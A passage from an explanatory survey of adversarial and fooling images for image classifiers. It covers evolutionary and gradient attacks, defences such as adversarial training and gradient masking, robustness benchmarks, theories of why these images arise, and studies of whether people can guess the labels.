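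AlexNet with a new last layer gained far less protection against CPPN images than the network that Nguyen and colleagues trained in full in 2014. The most likely reason is that training a whole network could develop new filters for CPPN patterns, while a new last layer can only reweigh the features that the old filters detect.

The ResNet-50 results show why testing with one search is not enough. After retraining, SPOOF, which changes one colour value at a time, reached almost full confidence. The direct encoding succeeded for only 35% of classes, so testing with it alone would have suggested that retraining had almost solved the problem. SPOOF scored higher after retraining than before, but it also had 150,000 queries per class instead of 50,000, so the higher scores do not mean that retraining made the networks easier to fool.

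### Gradient masking

A defence can also make an attack fail without making the classifier harder to fool. Gradient masking does this by removing or distorting the gradients that lead towards the decision boundary, the set of images where the classifier's label changes from one class to another. It leaves the boundary roughly where it was.

Suppose a classifier takes a single grey pixel with value x as input. It outputs "cat" below 100 and "dog" from 100 upwards, and its score for "dog" is x − 100. At x = 97 the gradient is 1, so an attacker can tell that raising the value will raise the score. Now suppose a step before the classifier rounds x to the nearest multiple of 8. Every value from 92 to just under 100 becomes 96, so a tiny change at 97 has no effect on the score and the gradient is zero. But 100 rounds up to 104, which is still classified as "dog", so the boundary stays at 100. A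 mutation that adds a random whole number between −12 and 12 to 97 crosses it 40% of the time.

Training can mask gradients too. Alzantot and colleagues cite evidence that a network trained against a simple one-step gradient attack learns to make its gradients point in the wrong direction. They also cite a 2018 analysis of nine defences that were said to withstand white-box attacks, which found that seven relied on masked gradients.

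A gradient-free search can expose misleading gradients. Someone with the network's weights can do everything that someone with only its scores can, so the best white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading, or the tester ran the white-box attack badly. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing tool that makes this comparison before the main evaluation, with a threshold of 0.15 for the gap. If both attacks fail, the comparison is inconclusive, because both may be weak.

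### GenAttack on defended networks

Alzantot and colleagues ran GenAttack against four defences. Ensemble adversarial training also trains the classifier on correctly labelled images that fool other networks. Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values, here from 256 levels to 32 by dropping three bits. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Total variance minimisation drops half the pixels at random and rebuilds a smoother picture from the rest.

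| Dataset and defence | Largest change per value | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
| CIFAR-10, JPEG | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
| CIFAR-10, total variance minimisation | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 |
| ImageNet, none | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
| ImageNet, ensemble adversarial training | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 |
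| ImageNet, bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
| ImageNet, JPEG | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |

Ensemble adversarial training was then the leading ImageNet defence against attacks made on one network and transferred to another. GenAttack instead queried the defended network directly, which the training was not designed to resist. It needed roughly twice as many queries as it did without the defence, but still succeeded on 95% of the images. ZOO succeeded on only 6% of the same images, so a tester who used only ZOO would have concluded that the defence was excellent.

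The JPEG results need more caution because the limit is three times as large, about 38 steps out of 255 instead of 13. Even with the larger limit, GenAttack succeeded less often and needed more queries than on the undefended networks. JPEG compression therefore seems to give some protection, but it is hard to tell how much without a test at the 0.05 limit.

Total variance minimisation was the most effective defence, including at the larger limit, but it cut the classifier's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 80% to 40%. Retraining on transformed pictures can reduce that loss. Most of the query count comes from averaging the fitness over 32 queries per candidate. Alzantot and colleagues also counted a success only if the classifier gave the target label three times in a row. An image that gets the target label 80% of the time passes that test only about half the time, so the 70%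 success rate understates how often the defended classifier could be wrong.

### Gradient estimation and rounding

Attacks that estimate gradients, such as ZOO and NES, can be applied to defences with non-differentiable steps, because they submit images and compare the scores, as GenAttack does, without differentiating the classifier. Alzantot and colleagues are mistaken in stating that these attacks "cannot be directly applied" to such defences. Their own paper reports ZOO's success rates on ImageNet as 8% against bit-depth reduction and 0% against JPEG. ZOO was already a weak attack, with a success rate of only 18% on the undefended network.

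Rounding makes ZOO's estimates very noisy. If the rounding thresholds are 8 steps apart and ZOO raises and lowers a value by a tenth of a step, the two results fall on opposite sides of a threshold only 2.5% of the time. The other 97.5% of estimates are zero. When the results do straddle a threshold, the network's input changes by 8 steps instead of 0.2, so the estimate is about 40 times too large. The estimates are right on average, but ZOO would need a great many queries to average out the noise.

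NES benefits from changing every value at once. With a typical noise scale of 0.001, and pixel values spread evenly between the thresholds, each noise pattern pushes about 6,800 of an Inception-v3 input's 268,203 values across a threshold. The scores then differ between patterns, and NES can use those differences to estimate a gradient. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* describes the NES estimate as the gradient of a smoothed score, averaged over noise around the image. Smoothing turns the steps created by rounding into slopes. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) likewise describes a related estimator, SPSA, as a way to approximate gradients for objectives that cannot be differentiated analytically.

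GenAttack probably outperformed ZOO because it makes larger changes. Its starting population moves values by up to 13 steps, enough to cross a rounding interval 8 steps wide. This is a good reason to include a GA when testing such a defence, but masking can still hinder a GA. Rounding still creates plateaus, and it raised the number of queries GenAttack needed on both datasets.

### Adversarial training

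Adversarial training tries to move the decision boundary itself. Dong and colleagues give the standard formula, which in words is:

choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over training images x with labels y, of [the maximum, over permitted changes δ, of loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a change within the limit, and the outer minimum is the lowest the trainer can make that loss by adjusting the weights. In practice, the program attacks each batch of training images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

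Finding the exact maximum is too hard for a large network, so the program approximates it with an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated small steps along the gradient and moves the image back inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside. The results of training depend heavily on how good this attack is. Suppose four permitted changes to an image give losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.5. If the attack finds the change with a loss of 2.5, the network trains on a real weakness, but if it stops at 0.4, the network trains on a change it already handles and the weakness may remain.

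The same problem arises when testing the finished network. Its robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every permitted change. No attack tries every change, so a test can only give an upper limit on this figure. Only a successful attack lowers that limit. A certified defence instead proves that no permitted change can alter the label of a particular image.

A failed search can make a network look much harder to fool than it is, as the CIFAR-10 tests by Zarzecki and Arabas show. With a limit of 0.01 per value and no size penalty, their evolutionary methods succeeded on at most 2.6% of images, even though the network had no defence. At a limit of 0.2, little more than random noise fooled it on over half the images.

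The linear score from the comparison of search methods suggests what a gradient attack could do. With 3,072 values, the best of 500 uniform noise images at a limit of 0.2 shifts the score by about 19, while following the signs of the gradient at a limit of 0.01 shifts it by about 31. A real network is not linear over changes as large as 0.2, so this is only a rough guide, but the difference makes it likely that the searches failed because they were weak and that the network was easy to fool.

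### AutoAttack and the best published figures

Researchers therefore use a standard set of strong attacks. The most common is AutoAttack, whose settings are fixed, so nobody has to tune them for each defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, aimed at any wrong label.
- Auto-PGD aimed at chosen labels, with a loss built from ratios of logit differences. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change this loss, so a network cannot hide its gradients simply by being extremely confident.
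- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, the random search described earlier, which needs no gradients.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly and all four attacks fail. Including Square Attack helps detect masked gradients. These four are only a sample of possible attacks. A checklist cited in the same paper also includes testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence.

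RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test and accepts adaptive attacks as a supplement. It restricts which classifiers may enter, to exclude defences that only disable gradient attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's entries with ordinary classifiers in July 2026.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per value | 8/255 | 4/255 |
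| Most robust network: accuracy under AutoAttack | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Most robust network: accuracy on unaltered images | 93.6% | 78.80% |
| Average accuracy under AutoAttack, all listed networks | 53.44% | 46.69% |
| Best ordinary classifier: accuracy on unaltered images | 99.50% | 91.00% |

The best CIFAR-10 network therefore loses about 18 percentage points of accuracy to attacks that change each value by at most 8 steps, and the best ImageNet network loses about 17 to attacks limited to 4 steps. GenAttack's limit of 0.05 is more than three times this ImageNet limit, so its success rates do not indicate how well it would work against these networks.

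Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. The leading robust networks trail the best ordinary classifiers by 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

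The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may lag behind the best current methods. Sources also disagree about which network ranks first on CIFAR-10. Bunzel names one that uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) names one by Bartoldson and colleagues. This may be because Bunzel ranks by the AutoAttack result, whereas RobustBench is meant to show the best known robust accuracy, which an adaptive attack can push below that result.

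### Population searches on a robust MNIST network

In 2025, *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* tested its population search on an adversarially trained MNIST network from a public challenge. The search could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 and make a million queries in total over five runs. The table shows the network's accuracy under each attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

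| Attack | Access | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Local Attack | White-box | 88.00% |
| Square Attack | Black-box | 88.25% |
| Consensus-based search | Black-box | 88.53% |
| PGD | White-box | 89.62% |
| SignHunter | Black-box | 91.47% |
| Black-box challenge winner, 2017 | Black-box | 92.76% |

Adversarial training clearly worked here. At the same limit, GenAttack had fooled an undefended MNIST network on every image, even though it had to produce a chosen label, which is harder than producing any wrong one. The networks and searches differ, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

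The population search also beat PGD by about one point, even though PGD could use the network's gradients and both attacks could make the same changes. This suggests that the gradients were somewhat misleading, or that PGD would have benefited from more restarts. The network's accuracy under the 2017 black-box winner was more than four points higher than under the best attack in the table, which came later, so anyone who relied on the 2017 result would have overestimated the network's robustness.

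### Few-pixel attacks on robust networks

A classifier that resists small changes across the whole picture may not resist large changes to a few pixels. Alzantot and colleagues note that networks trained with PGD under an L-infinity limit are less robust when the size of a change is measured in other ways. Few-pixel attacks therefore need their own tests and their own version of adversarial training.

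*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) examines such tests on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. The standard test combines Sparse-RS, the random search mentioned earlier, with two versions of a gradient attack called sparse PGD. On CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse PGD, that attack left 75% to 84% of images still correctly classified, while Sparse-RS left only 35% to 61%, so testing with sparse PGD alone would have greatly overestimated these networks' robustness.

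The study attributes the failure to how each attack accepts changes. Sparse PGD follows the gradient to each new candidate, even if the result is worse. Sparse-RS keeps a candidate only if it improves the score, as an evolutionary search with a population of one would. On the networks trained against sparse PGD, pixels that ranked higher by gradient tended to be less useful in practice, so following the gradient hindered the attack.

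A simplified calculation in the paper shows how much this selection helps. In it, an attack may change 20 of a picture's 1,024 pixels and must include at least ten of the 50 that are helpful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. The calculation assumes that all helpful pixels contribute equally, which makes the search easier than it would be on a real network.

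Gradients can still make attacks on robust classifiers stronger. On one robust ImageNet network, with 50 pixels allowed to change, the gradient-free Sparse-RS left 40.3% of images correctly classified, while sparse PGD left only 30.5%. The study's own attack uses gradients to suggest which pixels to change, but keeps a change only if it improves the true score. This attack was stronger than the combined standard test, or within one percentage point of it, in 17 of 18 settings. It was significantly stronger in eight, where the standard test had overestimated the networks' robustness.

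Neither this study nor the MNIST test included a conventional GA. Their results support combining gradient attacks with a search that keeps only improvements, but they don't show that crossover would help.

### Randomised inputs and query monitoring

Some defences hinder searches against a classifier more than they strengthen the classifier itself. For example, a service can make small random changes to each input, which makes the feedback to a search less reliable. Large random changes can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, as total variance minimisation did.

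A service can also monitor its queries. GenAttack typically submits about 11,000 altered copies of one photograph to an undefended ImageNet classifier, a pattern few ordinary users produce. An operator who notices this pattern can slow or block the account. Some legitimate uses, such as processing video frames, also involve many similar images. Monitoring makes a search harder to complete but doesn't change which images the network misclassifies, so the network still needs a robustness test with monitoring switched off.

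## Why evolved images work and how they relate to other adversarial examples

GenAttack exploits the fact that a classifier's label can change when a photograph is altered so slightly that people hardly notice. Images evolved without a starting photograph exploit a separate weakness, which is that a classifier can be highly confident about images that look nothing like a photograph.

A classifier can be sensitive to small changes without being overconfident on inputs unlike any real example, or the other way around. Suppose a classifier identifies animals by a single measurement, which is close to −10 for every cat and close to 10 for every dog. If the boundary is at 0 and confidence grows with distance from it, a small change to a cat's or dog's measurement never alters the label, but the classifier labels a measurement of 1,000 "dog" with near certainty.

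Radial basis function (RBF) networks compute their scores from an input's distance to stored points, so their confidence is low for inputs far from those points. Goodfellow and colleagues made one misclassify 55.4% of MNIST digits by changing each pixel value by up to 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. Its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, which is possible because its outputs don't have to add up to one. It never gave any class more than 50% confidence on random noise.

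### Linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples mainly to the effect calculated earlier for a linear score, in which thousands of tiny changes add up. Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks are not linear overall.

If the proposal is right, one step along the signs of the gradient should often fool a network, and the table shows that it often did. Softmax regression is a linear classifier, and maxout networks are made of piecewise linear units.

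| Classifier | Change per value | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 (rescaled pixels) | 87.2% | 96.6% |

They also moved one digit further and further in this direction. The logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, which helps explain why a search without gradients can find them. The search only needs to find a change with a large enough component in the gradient direction.

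Linearity can also explain why classifiers are confident about images far from photographs, because a linear score keeps growing with distance. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the MNIST maxout network 10,000 images of random noise, and it assigned more than 50% confidence to some digit for 98.35% of them. But they drew the noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the pixel values fell outside the valid range of 0 to 1.

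Legal noise is less effective. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured an average top confidence of 46.3% on such noise for an MNIST network and 82.5% for a CIFAR-10 network. When they searched near each noise image, changing pixel values by up to 0.3, both averages rose to 100%. An image far from the training data does not always get high confidence, but searching near a noise image can find one that does.

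Linearity explains how small effects can add up, but not why training produces weights that allow this. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network could in principle represent a function that resists small changes to its input, so on their account the weakness is not inevitable.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a proof that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions, even for a perfect classifier, provided that the density of each class stays below a fixed bound. Natural photographs probably occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, which would make that bound very large and the guarantee weak. The paper also notes that earlier empirical work did not test how vulnerability changes with resolution for the same kind of picture.

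### Learning only what separates the classes

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary classifier can be confident about images very unlike photographs because it learns the probability of a label given an image, but not how likely the image itself is.

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, lion and tiger, and both animals are equally common. A certain pattern of static has a probability of 10^−900 among lion photographs and 10^−905 among tiger photographs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "lion" is

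10^−900 / (10^−900 + 10^−905) = 99.999%

The pattern would almost never occur in a photograph of either animal, but it is 100,000 times more likely in one of a lion, so "lion" is the right choice if those are the only two possibilities. An image needs only the features that distinguish its class, not everything a real member of the class would have, which fits the evolved "baseball" with its red stitching on white.

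The account explains why a classifier can be confident about a strange image, but it doesn't show that this confidence is inevitable. RBF networks also learn to separate classes, yet they become less confident as images get farther from the training data. The account also doesn't explain why decision boundaries lie so close to photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a generative model, which also estimates how likely an image is, might be harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative model that misclassified 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits and found that small changes to the digits raised its error rate to 97.5%. This is strong evidence that generative training does not by itself prevent adversarial examples, but it doesn't show whether such a model could recognise static as unlikely. Hein and colleagues cite work in which generative models assigned high likelihoods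 to images from outside their training classes, so these estimates may not be reliable enough to identify fooling images.

### A proof for ReLU networks

Hein and colleagues proved that high confidence far from the data is almost unavoidable for a common type of network, built from linear layers and ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged). Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

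The proof takes any input x and multiplies all its values by a growing number α, which moves the input away from the origin along a straight line. A line cannot leave one of these regions and return to it, and the number of regions is finite, so the input eventually stays in one region. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α increases.

Suppose the final region has these logits along the line:

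cat = 0.5α + 1 and dog = 0.3α + 1.5

The cat logit leads by 0.2α − 0.5, so softmax gives

p(cat) = 1 / [1 + exp(0.5 − 0.2α)]

| α | Cat's lead | p(cat) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 42.6% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 81.8% |
| 30 | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| 50 | 9.5 | 99.99% |

As α grows, p(cat) approaches 100%. The same happens with more classes, unless two of them have exactly the same linear weights in that region, which is very unlikely after normal training. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only increases the α needed to reach a given confidence. With a divisor of 10, the example reaches 99.6% at an α of about 278 instead of 30.

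The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have an upper limit. If that limit is 1 and the brightest value in x is 0.5, α cannot exceed 2. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the values back to the allowed range. On four datasets, the network's confidence stayed above 95% for between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images. The typical α for CIFAR-10 was 8.1, which would clip about 88% of the values to the maximum, so these images are mostly white with darker specks.

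The experiment is good evidence that the problem extends to legal images. However, the proof guarantees high confidence only in some class, not in one the searcher chooses, and it does not apply to vision transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear. Yet Gupta and colleagues found that a vision transformer was easier to fool with static than two CNNs were, so ReLUs cannot be the whole explanation.

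### Predictive patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) use properties of the data to explain why small changes to a photograph can change the label a classifier gives it. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change to the image. Training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust or visible to people. An attack can then reverse the non-robust features while the visible ones stay the same.

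They tested this by training a network on pictures that all seemed to have wrong labels:

1. Choose a wrong label for each training picture.
2. Use gradients to make a small change that leads an ordinary network to give the picture that label.
3. Store the altered picture under the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these pictures only.
5. Test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

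An altered image of a cat labelled "frog" still looks like a cat. If the changes were meaningless noise, a new network trained on such images should learn nothing that helps it recognise real frogs.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

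The last row is the strongest evidence. If every cat is labeled "frog", a network that relies on the visible features will also label real cats "frog" and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, when guessing would give 10%, so it learned something useful from the changes.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that small changes can also carry faint traces of visible features, so the random-label result needs more caution. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label pictures, but only 6.8% with fixed wrong labels. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share of the random-label result than Goh's comparison suggests. The fixed-label result is unaffected.

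Other adversarial examples contain no such useful features. Nakkiran (*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, 2019) designed an attack that pushes one network towards a wrong label while pushing ten others towards the correct one. It fooled its target on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures. A network trained on the altered pictures, each labelled as the next class, had only 2.5% accuracy on correctly labelled pictures. It gave the shifted label to 75.9% of them, which means it had learned from the visible features rather than the attack's changes.

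Nakkiran also built a dataset of images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart even after changes of 0.9 per pixel value. But when a network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its predictions on almost every test image. The vulnerability came from overfitting, since the images had no hidden predictive pattern to exploit.

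Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that such cases exist and say they never meant to rule them out. They claim that removing flaws in training will not be enough as long as networks also use fragile features that really predict the label. The two sets of experiments are compatible. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls examples that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

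None of these experiments used fooling images. A direct test would be to train a network on evolved static or patterns, using the labels the fooled classifier gave them, and see whether it could recognise photographs.

### Superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a newer explanation based on superposition, the idea that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. Each feature is a direction, and the directions cannot all be at right angles when they outnumber the dimensions. Activating one feature therefore slightly activates others.

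Overlap between features does little harm when only a few are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If a "dog" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features, raising each of the 100 by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to "dog". The necessary change to the image could look like noise, because the 100 features have nothing else in common.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack, using toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks used more superposition and became more vulnerable. Under one type of attack, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability, but the trained networks were often more robust than their superposition predicted,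 so the way features overlap probably matters too.

The evidence from real classifiers is less direct, because nobody can measure their superposition exactly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. These worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition. In the last group of layers, images altered by many small gradient steps activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. Images altered by a single gradient step activated 128, so an attack does not have to activate many extra features there.

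Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the superposition in ResNet18, and they say that other causes may also contribute. The toy experiments make superposition a credible cause of adversarial examples, but how much it contributes in image classifiers is unknown. Superposition could also explain why predictive patterns in the data are fragile, so both this explanation and the one by Ilyas and colleagues could be true.

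### The size of class regions

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes a single explanation for both facts. It concerns the region of image space containing all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. If this region extends in almost every direction, it will contain many images of static and also come close to photographs of other classes.

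To measure the region, they started from many random noise images and used gradients to move each one into it. They then computed the participation ratio of the resulting images:

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The variances are measured along the images' main directions of variation. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 1.2. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

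Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower ratios, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250. In the most robust networks, some images from the classes with the lowest ratios looked like horses, dogs or deer instead of noise.

Every such region technically has all 3,072 dimensions, because a confidence above 90% stays above 90% if any pixel changes by a small enough amount. The ratio instead measures how evenly the sampled images spread out, which depends partly on how they were made. Images that begin as noise and move only a short way keep most of the noise's even spread, so a high ratio is good evidence that static lies close to the region, but weaker evidence about the region's overall shape.

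The link to small changes is also incomplete. In a simplified model that treats the class region as an ellipsoid, raising the region's dimension to the maximum reduces its squared distance to a random image from about 500 to 50. That leaves an L2 distance of about 7, while changing every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 1.7. The correlation between robustness and the ratio across networks could also arise because adversarial training affects each separately.

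### Whether the search method matters

Fooling images can be made without evolution. Goodfellow and colleagues started with random noise and took a single gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. The network gave that class at least 50% confidence in 75.3% of attempts on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They called the evolutionary search "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. That criticism is fair only when the attacker has the network's gradients, not just its scores. Their 50% threshold was also much lower than the 99% confidence that many evolved images reached.

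The difference between evolved static and CPPN patterns suggests that the encoding affects an image's appearance more than the search method does. Nguyen and colleagues also made images using gradients, starting from the average ImageNet image with a little noise, and the results had traces of the target class. When they added a penalty that shrank the pixel values towards the average, the images became more recognisable and mean confidence was 98.6%. With more blurring, many classes never reached 99% confidence.

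How often adversarial images transfer between networks depends on the goal of the search. In Nakkiran's experiments, an ordinary gradient attack with changes of up to 8/255 made a newly trained network of the same design output the chosen wrong label 52.1% of the time. An attack that also pushed ten other networks towards the correct label transferred only 0.8% of the time. Both attacks used gradients and the same limit on changes, and differed only in their objective. A GA could use the second objective by adding the other networks' scores for the correct label to its fitness.

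Evolved CPPN images often kept their label on a second network of the same design but usually lost it on a different one. This doesn't show whether evolved or gradient-made images transfer better, because Nguyen and colleagues did not run the transfer test on their static or gradient-made images. Nakkiran's transfer rates are not directly comparable, since they are for altered photographs in ten classes, while the ImageNet figures for CPPNs are for patterns in 1,000 classes. A fair comparison would start the evolutionary and gradient searches from the same images and stop them at the same confidence.

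Ilyas and colleagues suggest that adversarial changes transfer because networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile features. Of the five network designs they tested, those that learned more from the wrongly labelled pictures were also more vulnerable to transferred attacks. Nakkiran's attack rarely transferred, which fits this explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to networks learning similar linear weights, which could describe the same thing.

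### Rejecting unlikely inputs

A system could refuse to label images that are unlike its training data, which should work better against static than against small changes to photographs. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, uniform static typically has an L2 distance of at least 16 from a CIFAR-10 picture. Changing each value by at most 8/255 moves a picture by no more than about 1.7, so a detector that allows for ordinary variation between photographs can easily accept the altered one.

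Hein and colleagues tested a related training method of their own, ACET. It searches near each of many noise images for the point where the network is most confident, then trains the network to spread its probability evenly across the classes there. The system rejects any image whose top confidence is below a threshold. The table gives CIFAR-10 results with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary test photographs.

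| Input | Ordinary training: mean confidence | Ordinary training: accepted | ACET: mean confidence | ACET: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% | 81.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise after a search for high confidence | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.2% | 0.8% |
| Photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 71.5% | 76.4% | 71.1% |
| Photographs with adversarial changes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% | 59.0% |

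ACET caught almost all the noise without making the classifier less accurate, but it still accepted 59% of the altered photographs, down from 100%. Hein and colleagues had not trained it on such images.

The search during training was essential. A simpler version that trained only on the noise images rejected ordinary noise perfectly, but accepted 98.3% of noise images after a search. An evolutionary search would probably also find images that this version wrongly accepts.

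Even ACET might not lower a classifier's confidence on structured patterns such as CPPN images. It hardly changed the confidence on photographs of other classes, which suggests that it trains classifiers to reject noise more than unfamiliar content in general.

Altered photographs may need a different test. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes detecting adversarial examples by covering parts of an image and checking whether the label changes, because these examples tend to lie close to a boundary between classes. The test suits attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, such as GenAttack. A search that continues until the classifier is highly confident, like the Luxembourg algorithm, could move further from the boundary and be harder to detect.

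### Whether people can guess the label

Nguyen and colleagues described their fooling images as unrecognisable without testing this on other people. Zhou and Firestone tested it in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). They showed people 48 of the CPPN images and asked them to choose the label a machine had given each one. Another test used eight of the evolved static images.

| Images | Options | People chose the machine's label | Chance |
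|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN | Machine's label or a random other label | 74% | 50% |
| CPPN | Machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| CPPN | All 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Static | All eight labels | 29% | 12.5% |

When the alternative label was random, 98% of the participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can often anticipate how a machine will classify such images.

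Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers disputed the strength of that agreement in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). Counting the people who beat chance shows that agreement exists, but not how strong it is. With all 48 labels available, people matched the machine on about five of the 48 images, where guessing would match one.

The number of options affects how well people do, even after correcting for guessing. If people knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, a score of 74% with two options would mean that they knew 48% of them, while a score of 10% with 48 options would mean that they knew only 8%. The images and labels are the same, so the difference must come from the task. People can often use a vague resemblance to rule out one random label, but seldom to pick the right one from 48.

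In one of their new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues asked people to choose between four labels for each image. When the three alternatives also shared visible features with the image, agreement with the classifier fell almost to the 25% expected by chance. For some other methods of making fooling images, they found no agreement.

The two studies fit the idea that evolved patterns contain a few features of their target class. People can use these features to choose the target class when the alternatives lack them, without necessarily seeing the object. The tests, like softmax, allowed only answers from a fixed list, so someone who saw only red lines on white could still choose "baseball".
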